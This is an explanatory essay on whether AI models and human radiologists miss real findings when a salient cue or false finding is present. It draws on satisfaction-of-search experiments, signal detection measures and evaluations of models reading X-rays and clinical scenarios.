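# Why AI models drop correct findings when a salient cue or a false finding is added

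## What it means for a cue to suppress a finding

Generative AI models can write reports on scans and patient records. A single report may describe something that the case does not support and also leave out something that is really there. Human readers make a related mistake called satisfaction of search, in which a radiologist who has found one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another. It is still an open question whether models similarly drop a correct finding because a false or eye-catching one is added.

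In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) describe a case with both errors. They gave five AI models 50 hard cases, each with one image. One image was a urogram, an X-ray of the urinary tract taken after an injection of contrast dye. It showed a left ureterocele, in which the lower end of the ureter balloons into the bladder. Radiologists could see this clearly, but OpenAI's GPT-5 failed to identify it. In its reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, GPT-5 instead described multiple cysts in both kidneys, which were normal, and then diagnosed polycystic kidney disease.

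Several explanations fit the case equally well. Inventing the cysts may have led GPT-5 to miss the real ureterocele. Or it may have missed the ureterocele first and then invented the cysts because the prompt demanded a diagnosis. It may also read urograms badly and have made both errors for that reason. The prompt allowed only a single diagnosis on a single line, so any wrong answer would have excluded the right one. (The successor test, RadLE 2.0, lets a model answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.) Chance may have played a part too. When the researchers ran GPT-5 three times on the same cases, its scores agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.59 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

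Datta and colleagues call the patterns in the traces tendencies and don't claim that they are mechanisms. The case is also dated. GPT-5 scored 30% on the 50 cases, compared with 83% for board-certified radiologists. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51% two months later.

### Counting the two errors

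A finding is one reportable fact about a case, such as a collapsed lung on a scan or an allergy in a record. An omission is a real and relevant finding that the output leaves out. A commission is a finding in the output that the case does not support. GPT-5's answer on the urogram has one omission and one commission, if the cysts count as a single finding.

Three common scores summarise these errors. Precision is the share of the model's stated findings that are correct, so commissions lower it. Recall is the share of the case's real findings that the model states, so omissions lower it. F1 combines the two:

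F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 equals 2C ÷ (2C + omissions + commissions), where C is the number of correct findings in the output. For a given C, one omission lowers F1 as much as one commission, and very different reports can get the same score. In a hypothetical case with six real findings, a model that states three of them and adds nothing false has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A model that states all six and invents six more has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and the same F1. A clinician would hardly treat the two reports as interchangeable. Using F1 means implicitly accepting a judgement about how many invented findings are as bad as one missed finding (the cost ratio).

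Nor is either error much use as a measure on its own. A model can avoid omissions by reporting everything and commissions by reporting nothing, which is why *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) argues for measuring both together. (A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text.)

### Seeing less and reporting less

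Recall can fall because a reader sees less. It can also fall because the reader sees as much as before and has become less willing to report it. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research, separates the two. On this theory each case gives the reader some amount of evidence for a finding, and the reader reports the finding when the evidence passes a decision threshold, also called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the typical evidence in cases that have the finding and in cases that lack it, in units of the spread. (In medicine "sensitivity" often means recall, which is a different quantity.)

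Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas. Let H be the hit rate, the share of cases with the finding in which the reader reports it, and FA the false-alarm rate, the share of cases without it in which the reader reports it anyway. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve and c is the threshold. A positive c means a reader reluctant to report. A d′ of 0 is guessing, and values of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to about 69%, 84% and 93% balanced accuracy in the table that *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) supplies.

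In an invented example, a reader starts with 80% hits and 20% false alarms, a d′ of 1.68. Then hits drop to 60%. If false alarms stay at 20%, d′ falls to 1.10 and the reader discriminates less well. If false alarms drop to 8%, d′ is 1.66, almost unchanged, and the reader has only become more cautious. Recall is 60% either way, so a study that reports missed findings without reporting false alarms cannot distinguish poorer discrimination from greater caution. Both patterns have been found in radiologists. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, call fewer hits with unchanged false alarms Type I and fewer of both Type II.

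The distinction also applies to language models. Dong and colleagues tested two small models on when to call a software tool. The models had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

Some evidence suggests that changing a prompt mainly affects the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, held a set of safe and unsafe requests fixed and varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. Across 13 models, the type of prompt explained about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the refusal threshold and 8% of that in d′. However, refusing a request differs greatly from reporting a collapsed lung, and a cue inside an image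 may have a different effect from an instruction.

### Four ways to leave a finding out

Omissions look the same in a model's answer whatever caused them. The simplest explanation is that the model never detected the finding. In one RadLE case, the patient had portal hypertension (high pressure in the veins that feed the liver), but GPT-5 fixed on an artefact in the spleen and overlooked both the scarred liver and the swollen veins of the oesophagus. Even this case is uncertain, because a model may hold information that it never writes in its reasoning trace.

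A model can also detect a finding but fail to report it. GPT-5 noted a slender heart and flattened diaphragms on an abnormal chest X-ray, which are signs of over-inflated lungs, but concluded that the X-ray was normal.

Sometimes a model omits a finding because the prompt excludes it. Another RadLE patient had two abnormal bridges between bones of the foot. GPT-5 identified both in its trace but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested a stricter instruction, telling models to report only a lung nodule. A model that omits a collapsed lung under that instruction is following it, so any fault lies with the request.

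A salient cue is anything in the image, the prompt or the supplied evidence that draws a model towards one finding, true or false. A cue suppresses a real finding when the model reports that finding without the cue but omits it when the cue is added to the same case. This definition compares only the model's outputs, so it doesn't specify the mechanism. With the cue present, the model may fail to detect the finding, or may detect it but leave it out of its answer.

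It is not always clear whether a finding was suppressed or excluded. Shin also used the instruction "provide a detailed work-up of the nodule", which narrows the task without forbidding anything, and he rejects the objection that a model omitting other findings is only following instructions. People miss a gorilla walking through a basketball game because an experimenter told them to count passes, and that instruction is how the experiment directs their attention. This reasoning seems right for an instruction that only narrows the task. An explicit ban on mentioning anything else is better treated separately, because omitting other findings is then what the prompt literally asks for.

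Displacement is a stronger claim than suppression. It means that adding the false finding causes the model to drop the true one. A cue could suppress a true finding and prompt a false one without either affecting the other.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model reads 100 cases, each with one true finding, and reports that finding in 80. A researcher then adds a misleading cue to every case and runs the model again. This time the model drops 16 of the 80 findings. It also adds a false finding in 40 of those 80 cases, and it drops the true finding in 12 of these 40 and in 4 of the other 40. When the researcher reruns the original cases without the cue, the model still drops 6 of the 80 findings.

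| Second run | Cases with the true finding at baseline | Findings lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, and the model adds a false finding | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Cue, and the model adds no false finding | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Cue, all cases | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Plain rerun, no cue | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |

We estimate the cue's effect as the excess loss, which is 16 − 6 = 10 findings out of 80, or 12.5%. All 16 missing findings fit the definition of a suppressed finding, but we can't tell from the data which 6 or so would have gone missing without the cue.

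The plain rerun loses findings because the researcher follows only cases where the baseline run succeeded, and those cases can only stay the same or get worse. Suppose the model always reports the finding in 68 of 100 cases, never reports it in 8, and reports it half the time in the remaining 24. On average, the baseline run catches 68 + 12 = 80. On a rerun, the model misses 6 of those 12 and catches 6 of the 12 it missed before, so it still scores 80. A researcher who follows only the 80 baseline successes sees 6 losses and no gains, even though the model has not changed. If p is the chance of a report in a given case, the expected share of baseline successes lost is the sum of p(1 − p) over all cases divided by the sum of p, which is zero only when every p is 0 or 1.

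Shin restricts his measure in this way, to cases where the model reports the finding under an open instruction. The restriction makes sense because a model cannot suppress a finding it could never report. The gap he found for OpenAI's GPT-4o under the "detailed work-up" instruction, 92 percentage points, is far too big for rerun noise to explain, but smaller effects need the control. Setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most likely next word, does not remove rerun noise. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two such runs of the same model.

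Research on human search had a related problem because many experiments counted misses of a second target only in trials where the observer had already found the other. Observers tend to find the easier target first, so the remaining targets were harder than average, and the effect looked larger than it was. Adamo and colleagues list four calculations on one data set, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) ranging from 0.93 to 1.63 depending on which trials each included.

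A rerun is not a sufficient control, because the cue changes the input's wording as well as its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam-style clinical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer in 14.1%. In a second experiment, on triage decisions, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect larger than the model's run-to-run variation, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when measured against the paraphrase baseline. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found that harmless rewording moved scores far more than plain reruns did. In the invented example, the researcher should therefore also test an irrelevant sentence as long as the cue. If that sentence alone made the model lose 13 of the 80 findings, the cue's content could account for only 3 of the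 16 losses. For a cue inside an image, the equivalent is a control edit, which is an equally large change to a harmless part of the image.

A model that reports a finding in nearly every case will appear to detect it at baseline, and will then appear to suppress it once something makes the model give shorter answers. Testing cases that lack the finding helps rule this out. When Shin asked models to describe chest images with no foreign object, GPT-4o reported one in 36% of them. GPT-4o and the other three models still had higher hit rates than false-alarm rates, with d′ between 1.38 and 2.32, so the baseline reports did reflect some real detection.

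The most suggestive figures in the table, 30% against 10%, are consistent with displacement but don't establish it. The model loses three times as many true findings in cases where it adds a false one, but the two groups of 40 cases were formed by the model's own errors rather than assigned by the researcher. If the 40 cases with false findings were all blurred scans, for example, blur could make the model more likely to invent a finding and, separately, more likely to drop a faint true one. The table would then look the same even if the false finding had no effect. The model could also drop the true finding first and then fill the gap with a false one.

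The rerun is a partial check. If 5 of its 6 losses were among the cases that later attracted a false finding, those cases were already less stable, and the excess losses shrink to 7 of 40 for them against 3 of 40 for the other cases. The remaining gap is still open to doubt, because cases may differ in how they respond to a cue as well as in how stable they are without one.

Settling the matter requires an experiment in which the researcher controls which cases get a false finding. The researcher could begin the model's answer with a false finding in a random half of the cases and with a neutral sentence of the same length in the other half, then let the model finish every answer. Random assignment would spread the blurred scans evenly over both halves. Radiology researchers have used a similar design since the 1990s, as Adamo and colleagues describe. Readers see an image with a real lesion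 and the same image with a simulated nodule added, and the researchers compare how well readers detect the original lesion in each. Readers should report the nodule, however, so the design tests whether one correct finding makes them more likely to miss another.

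## Experiments on human readers

Satisfaction of search is named for an explanation that Tuddenham gave in a 1962 paper and Smith gave in a 1967 book. They proposed that the first abnormality gives the image a meaning, and the reader is satisfied with that meaning and stops searching too soon. As a remedy, Tuddenham suggested that radiologists examine every film in a fixed order, perhaps after training with an automatic scanning device. According to the review by Adamo and colleagues, nobody tested the explanation for about 30 years.

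Later experiments have established the effect more firmly than its cause. They also had most of the problems that make it hard to show that one finding causes a model to miss another.

### The same radiograph with and without a nodule

The practice of comparing the same chest radiograph with and without a simulated lung nodule goes back to a 1990 study by Kevin Berbaum of the University of Iowa and his colleagues. They measured how well readers detected the native abnormality, the one the patient really had, in each version. They chose nodules because few other abnormalities look realistic when simulated.

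Readers also rated their confidence, which let the researchers draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the reader's threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for one who guesses.

Because the two images differ only in the nodule, poor image quality cannot explain why readers do worse on the one with the nodule. Researchers have since found the effect in abdominal and skeletal X-rays and in scans of patients with several injuries. It may account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error.

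However, Berbaum's design counts every miss of the native abnormality, whether the reader reported the nodule first, second or not at all. It therefore measures the effect of adding the nodule, which is suppression as defined earlier, but doesn't show that finding the nodule causes the additional misses. Adamo and colleagues point out that a second target might lower the hit rate by its "mere presence", even when the reader does not find it first.

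### Faint faces in a forest

Experiments with real radiographs need radiologists, who are hard to recruit. For *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a task that resembles reading a radiograph but that anyone can do. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest and jungle and asked people to find the "ghosts". An algorithm measured how closely each face matched every patch of the scene. Faces were faint in closely matching patches and conspicuous in less similar ones. Some faces were happy and others angry, to mimic the different types of abnormality in a medical image.

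Each scene came in three versions: one with both faces, one with only the conspicuous face, and one with only the faint face. The versions were otherwise identical, and each participant saw only one of them. When participants found a face, they clicked on it, answered three short questions about it, and went back to searching until they decided they had finished. They had 30 minutes for 60 scenes. Of these, 36 came from the matched triplets, 12 were fillers with one conspicuous face, and 12 were fillers with no face.

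The 60 lay observers found the faint face 58.3% of the time when it was alone, but 48.1% of the time when it appeared with a conspicuous face. They found the conspicuous face 95% of the time, whether it was alone or with the faint one. They seldom clicked where there was no face (4.6% of trials with one face and 3.2% with two).

To test whether people stopped searching early once they had found a face, the researchers compared two kinds of trial in which participants missed a faint face. In the first, the faint face was the only one in the scene. In the second, the scene also held a conspicuous face, which the participant found. Excluding time spent answering questions, participants searched for an average of 16.5 seconds in the first kind of trial and 12.8 seconds in the second, so they gave up sooner when they had already found a face.

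On separate trials with a single conspicuous face, participants' average search time after reporting it ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. Those who searched longer found more of the faint faces in two-face scenes (a correlation of 0.54), and their detection of faint faces fell less when the conspicuous face was present (−0.32). The second correlation is more informative, because a careful person would presumably find more faint faces in any scene. But it is modest and accounts for only about 10% of the variation between people. The researchers also did not make anyone search for longer, so people who stop early may differ in other ways that affect the result.

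Hollingworth and colleagues repeated the task with 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna. The radiologists found the faint face 68.5% of the time when it was alone and 50.0% when it was beside a conspicuous one. They too ended trials sooner after finding a conspicuous face, taking 21.2 seconds compared with 31.9. Because of a programming error, the 21.2 seconds includes the time they took to report that face, so the gap in search time was probably wider.

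The radiologists lost 18.5 points and the lay observers lost 10.2, but this comparison is uncertain because each radiologist saw only six scenes of each kind and the researchers had estimated that they needed 40 participants. The result suggests that experience with medical images gives little protection in a different kind of search, but it doesn't show how large the effect is when radiologists read radiographs.

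### Correcting for which target comes first

To test whether finding the conspicuous face makes people miss the faint target, a researcher has to look at the trials in which people found the face first. Selecting those trials exaggerates the effect, because it leaves out the easy trials in which people found the faint target first. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) shows that this selection can even create an apparent effect where there is none.

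Becker and colleagues give an example in which the usual calculation shows a loss that did not occur. Suppose people find target A 65% of the time and target B 90% of the time, and finding one does not affect finding the other. They will find both on 58.5% of trials and only B on 31.5%. If they find B first on four-fifths of the trials where they find both, then they find B first and A second on 46.8% of all trials. The usual calculation divides 46.8 by the sum of 46.8 and 31.5, which gives just under 60%, about five points below the 65% for A alone.

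Their correction works out what the biased figure should be if there were no effect, and compares the observed figure with that. In the form that Hollingworth and colleagues use,

expected hit rate = (p × q) ÷ (p × q + 1 − p)

where p is the hit rate for the faint target when it is alone, and q is the share of trials with both targets found in which the conspicuous one came first. The hit rate for the conspicuous target doesn't appear because it multiplies every term and cancels out.

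In the forest experiment, p was 0.583. Lay observers found the conspicuous face and then the other one on 41.1% of two-face trials, and found them in the reverse order on 5.6%, so q was about 0.88. The expected hit rate was about 55% (Hollingworth and colleagues report 55.4%), but the observed rate was 46.2%. The choice of trials therefore accounts for about 3 points of the apparent 12-point loss, leaving about 9. For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3% and the observed rate was 47.4%.

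The formula assumes that the chances of finding the two targets are independent. They probably aren't quite independent, since a reader who is paying attention should be more likely to find both. The expected rate would then be too low, and the real loss could be somewhat larger than the corrected one.

Some published effects probably would not survive the correction. When Becker and colleagues applied it to two of their own data sets, the modest effects in both were no longer significant. The effect in a third data set, from another laboratory, shrank but remained.

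### Why readers miss the second target

The first tests gave little support to the original explanation, that readers stop searching too early once they have found something. In 1991 Berbaum's group timed radiologists reading chest radiographs. They found the usual drop in detection when a nodule was added, but no difference in total reading time. Eye tracking in simpler search tasks showed that people rarely stop as soon as they find a first target. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) wrote that the early-stopping explanation was incorrect, although he allowed that stopping too soon contributes to some of the errors.

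But total reading time is a poor test of whether readers stop searching early. A reader who finds a nodule spends time examining and reporting it, and this can hide a shorter search of everything else. Berbaum's group found this pattern in 2013 with chest CT, which produces a stack of cross-sectional images. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices containing an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, with no significant difference in the total. In the forest experiment, search times in the two kinds of failed trial differed by almost four seconds, but the total times, which included reporting, were 16.88 and 16.90 seconds.

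Stopping early can also be reasonable. A third of the 36 forest scenes with a conspicuous face had a second face, while half of the 24 scenes without one had a faint face. A participant who had found a conspicuous face therefore had less reason to keep looking than one who had found nothing. Adamo and colleagues describe experiments in which people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first. Wolfe compares the decision to picking berries, where it makes sense to leave a bush once its yield drops below the average for the field. A radiologist who followed the same rule could miss a tumour that matters more than everything already found.

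Another explanation, called perceptual set, is that finding a first target leads the reader to look for more of the same. In a simulated baggage check with close to 100 kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when these shared a colour or category with the first, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical targets, so perceptual set cannot fully explain the misses. It is consistent with the finding that total reading time stays the same, since a reader could search for just as long while looking for the wrong thing. Wolfe cites an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for small, round, white nodules, and only four reported a large black gorilla that the experimenters had inserted. However, that experiment shows the effect of what the radiologists were looking for, not of something they had already found.

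The first target may also use up mental resources. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen as soon as they had found it. Clutter around a target made people more likely to miss it only if they had already found another. People were also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes landed on it roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. This brief lapse, called the attentional blink, helps to explain how someone can look straight at a target and not notice it. But it is too short to explain by itself why radiologists look at some abnormalities for several seconds without reporting them.

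In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues tried to combine these ideas in an attentional template theory. A template is the mental picture that guides a search. They proposed that the first target found becomes an active template in visual working memory, where it draws attention towards similar things and takes up capacity needed to recognise anything else. Detection recovers as the template fades, which would explain why people who search longer miss less.

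In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested part of the theory on simulated breast images containing masses and calcifications. Searchers found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone but 29.6% of second lesions. Novices found 36.7% of second lesions that resembled the first and 18.9% of those that did not, as the theory predicts. Searchers with breast-imaging experience found 29.4% and 29.8% respectively, so similarity made no difference to their detection rate. Both groups found similar second lesions faster than dissimilar ones.

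These results only partly support the theory, and the images may be a poor test of expertise. Experienced searchers detected no more lesions than novices did, and they clicked on a place with no lesion in over half of the single-lesion images. The overall loss of 22.6 points may also be an overestimate, because it comes from comparing matched images, and Becker and colleagues found that an earlier study using this method had substantially overstated the effect.

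No single explanation fits all of this evidence. Early stopping has no significant role in the template theory but a large one in the forest experiment. The tasks may partly explain the difference. People looking for a letter among a dozen others can check each one, but they never know whether they have finished searching for a camouflaged face. Reading radiographs seems closer to searching for the face.

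### Looked at but not reported

Eye tracking can show whether a reader looked at an abnormality they missed. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kundel and Nodine classified missed lung nodules by how long the reader's gaze rested near them. In about 30% of errors, the gaze never landed near the nodule, which they called a search error. In about 25%, it rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, and they assumed that the reader had not recognised the nodule. In about 45%, it rested there longer, and they assumed that the reader had noticed something and decided against reporting it.

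In most radiographic studies of satisfaction of search, readers looked at the abnormalities they missed. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists reading ten chest radiographs, each with and without an added nodule. The nodule lowered detection of the original abnormalities, as usual, but the radiologists looked at the abnormalities they missed for about as long with the nodule (7.80 seconds) as without it (7.45 seconds). In another study of chest radiographs, Samuel and colleagues (1995) found that readers' eyes had landed on about 90% of the targets they missed.

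In simpler laboratory searches, by contrast, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas targets in a laboratory display can be anywhere.

A reader can look at an abnormality for a long time and still fail to recognise it. The cut-off between failing to recognise an abnormality and deciding against it is a single length of gaze time, but some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues tried a more direct method, asking 20 readers to say aloud what they were attending to. According to the 2021 review, judged by these accounts, fewer of the misses were decisions to reject an abnormality than gaze times had implied, and more seemed to be failures of recognition. But the readers also showed less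 satisfaction of search while talking, so the method changed the effect it was meant to measure.

These gaze results are compatible with some early stopping. A reader might recognise a faint abnormality only on a second look, which a reader who stops early never takes. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how a shortened search could make readers miss abnormalities they had already looked at.

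Berbaum's later work suggests that an added finding instead raises the reader's threshold for reporting an abnormality. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest radiographs twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule did not measurably change how accurately they detected other abnormalities (P = .93), but it made them more reluctant to report those abnormalities (P < .001).

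The researchers recorded hits and false alarms at the strictest and most lenient thresholds that readers used. At the midpoint between these, the hit rate fell from 34.6% to 29.0% with the nodule present, and the false-alarm rate for abnormalities other than nodules fell from 11.5% to 7.5%. If we treat each midpoint as a single threshold, d′ goes from about 0.80 to 0.89 and c from about 0.80 to 1.00, which means the readers discriminated as well with the nodule as without it but reported fewer abnormalities.

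The earlier experiments gave a different result. When Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed their film studies from 1990 and 2000, they found a drop in accuracy and also a stricter threshold, which they had previously overlooked. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues also report that satisfaction of search lowers both true and false positives, whereas fatigue mainly lowers true positives. In the 2015 study, the researchers could not explain why the effect had changed. Digital images had replaced film by then, and the researchers suggest that changes in training and practice may be involved.

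The stricter threshold is the closest these experiments come to showing that readers detect a finding and then leave it out, but the evidence is indirect. A reader who searches less of the image will also report fewer abnormalities, both true and false. Berbaum and colleagues argue against this explanation because the nodule did not change inspection time. However, that was again a comparison of total times, and readers could have spent less of that time searching for anything other than the nodule.

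### Marks that point to the wrong place

Other experiments add a salient cue, such as the marks that computer-aided detection software places on suspicious areas of a scan. Unlike the nodule, such a cue is not itself a finding.

Even perfect computer-aided diagnosis marks don't remove satisfaction of search. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) gave 16 readers simulated marks that always pointed to the added nodule and nothing else. Readers found more of the nodules than in an earlier study without marks. But the nodules still reduced the ROC area for native abnormalities from 0.68 to 0.65, about as much as without marks. Readers also seemed more reluctant to report native abnormalities than in the unmarked studies (P = .052). The researchers suggest that readers may have searched less for these abnormalities.

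In one experiment on abdominal X-rays, readers missed more abnormalities when contrast dye was used to make parts of the image stand out. The experimenters suspected that the bright areas drew attention away from abnormalities elsewhere.

In experiments that Moher published in 2020, a conspicuous object that was never the target led people to give up sooner and miss more targets. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, then tested what happens when the cue is usually right. They showed 163 people displays of twelve letters on a noisy background and asked whether each display contained a T, which a third did. Some participants never saw a cue. For the others, a red circle surrounded the T in either 75% or 25% of the displays that contained a T, and a different letter in the rest.

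When the circle marked the T, both groups with cues did far better than the group without. When it marked something else, it did harm only in the group with the reliable cue. That group found the T 42% of the time, compared with 62% for the group with the unreliable cue and 63% for the group with no cue.

Response times suggest that people with the reliable cue had stopped looking. When a display had a circle but no T, they answered after 3.3 seconds, compared with about 4.5 seconds in the other groups. They were also quick when no circle appeared (3.5 seconds), which suggests that they generally searched less and that the circle itself had a smaller additional effect. The design partly justified searching less, because when the circled letter was not a T, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20% with the reliable cue and 43% with the unreliable one.

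Moher and colleagues did not track eye movements, so the claim that people never saw the missed T is an inference. An earlier experiment by Drew and others in 2012 supports it. Participants missed more targets when a mark highlighted something else, and they looked at less of the display when marks were present. In both studies, observers most likely never found the targets they missed. Neither study shows anyone noticing a target and then dismissing it because of the mark.

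A model that invents a finding and omits a real one would most resemble a reader whose first "finding" is a mistake. Hollingworth and colleagues, citing a 2005 mammography study by Mello-Thoms and others, describe this as an especially dangerous form of satisfaction of search because the lesion missed afterwards may be malignant. In a 2014 paper, Mello-Thoms and colleagues raised the possibility that satisfaction of search is really suppressed recognition, in which a reader who already holds a false belief looks at the second lesion but fails to recognise it. But when a reader makes the first mistake unaided, a difficult image could have caused both the mistake and the miss.

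An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing where the false mark goes. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs, first with boxes marking possible lesions and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers told them that the boxes came from an AI system, but had in fact arranged the boxes themselves. In 96 cases the box marked a real lesion. In 12 others there was a lesion but no box, and in another 12 there was a lesion but the only box was in the wrong place. The assignment of cases to these groups was random. The number of lesions that each radiologist found in the last two groups follows from the accuracy figures in the study:

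| Radiologist | No box on the image (of 12) | Same images, second session | False box elsewhere (of 12) | Same images, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Radiologist 2 found eight of the lesions when reading without boxes and none of them when a false box was on the image. The false box may not explain this drop, because the same radiologist also went from eight to two on images that had no box. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from trusting the software, even when it marked nothing, and the false box can have added little. The other two radiologists lost nothing overall. With three readers, 12 images per group and no repeat reading under the same conditions, the study can't show whether a false box does any harm of its own.

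The eye-tracking results cover only the images with a correctly marked lesion. On these, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer with boxes than without and looked at more of the lungs, which is the opposite of early stopping. However, all three read the images with boxes first, so some of the extra time may be due to unfamiliarity with the task. The results also do not show where Radiologist 2 was looking when they failed to report the lesions.

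The timing of a mark also seems to matter. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar compared marks that appeared with the mammogram and marks that appeared only after participants had searched it and given an answer, which they could then change. Participants missed fewer cancers overall with the delayed marks and raised no more false alarms. But when the mark was correct, they missed 11% of cancers if it was delayed and 6% if it was there from the start.

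Asking readers for an answer both before and after they see the marks also lets researchers observe a withdrawal directly, when a reader reports a cancer, sees a mark somewhere else and changes the answer. If a reader answers only once, researchers cannot tell whether the reader never saw a cancer or noticed it and then dismissed it.

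## Experiments that give models a narrow task or several targets

A model has no memory of earlier sessions, so a researcher can ask it about the same case twice and compare the answers directly. The human readers in Matsumoto's experiment needed at least two weeks between readings. Shin used this advantage in June 2026 to measure what he calls the inattentional gap. He gave models cases with two important findings, once with an open instruction to report everything and once with a narrow instruction about one of the findings. If R is 1 when the model reports the other finding and 0 when it does not, the gap for a case is

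gap = R(open) − R(narrow)

He averages this gap over the cases where R(open) is 1. The gap can then only be 0 or 1, so the average is the share of reportable findings that the model omits under the narrow instruction. Because both findings are real, the study can show suppression but not displacement.

### An emergency beside a nodule

In the main test, which used text, Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight emergencies, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with dangerous pressure around it), to make 64 scenarios. The four models tested mentioned the emergency almost every time when asked to "report all clinically significant findings", in 8% to 53% of scenarios when asked for "a detailed work-up of the nodule", and never when told to report only the nodule.

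When Shin repeated the work-up instruction three weeks later, the models completed the work-up in 91% of cases, so they were not failing at the task in general. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, still left out the emergency about 80% of the time, compared with more than 90% in the first run. The judges in the first run saw only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they may have missed emergencies mentioned near the end. OpenAI may also have changed the models between the two runs.

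The judges were two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were also among the models tested. The two agreed closely (a kappa of about 0.9), and excluding Haiku's judgments of its own answers changed no rate by more than 0.05. Shin, the study's only author, spot-checked their decisions, but no radiologist did. How well automatic graders notice omissions is a separate question, though checking for one named emergency should be among the easier cases.

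The 64 scenarios also contain only eight different emergencies. When Shin adjusted for this repetition, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's report rate widened from 2–14% to 0–23%, still far below its rate under the open instruction.

A bigger limitation is that each scenario states the emergency outright, so the models only had to decide whether to mention it. The text test therefore measures reporting separately from detection, but it can't show whether a narrow task also makes a model worse at finding abnormalities in an image.

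### A star on the lung

Shin adapted the gorilla experiment for images. He pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto the left or right lung in 12 chest images, which gave 48 test images. He asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they could see, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

| Model | Emergency reported in text, "detailed work-up" | Star reported, counting ribs | Star reported, open instruction | d′ for star and disc, open instruction |
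|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 79% | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 96% | 1.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% | 88% | 2.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% | 79% | 2.32 |

Random variation between runs can't explain these differences. It would have led the models to mention some objects in their rib-counting answers that they had left out of their open answers, and none of the four models did this on any of the 40 test images made from actual X-rays.

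However, the open instruction prompts the model to look for something artificial, so it is not a neutral baseline. Some of the gap may come from that prompting rather than from the counting task. GPT-4o raised false alarms only under the open instruction, which fits this explanation.

Shin gives no d′ for the counting task, but we can estimate one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. While counting, it reported about 62% of the stars and discs and raised no false alarms on 11 images without an object. With Shin's correction for rates of zero, this gives a d′ of about 2.0, close to the 2.09 under the open instruction. This estimate is rough because it relies on so few images without an object, but the counting task may have made Sonnet less likely to mention the object without making it worse at detecting it. The two OpenAI models had no hits and no false alarms while counting, so we can't usefully estimate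 d′ for them.

Shin later found that the 12 images included two duplicates, a labelled anatomical drawing and a photograph of old X-ray equipment. Removing these left eight distinct X-rays and did not reverse any of the comparisons.

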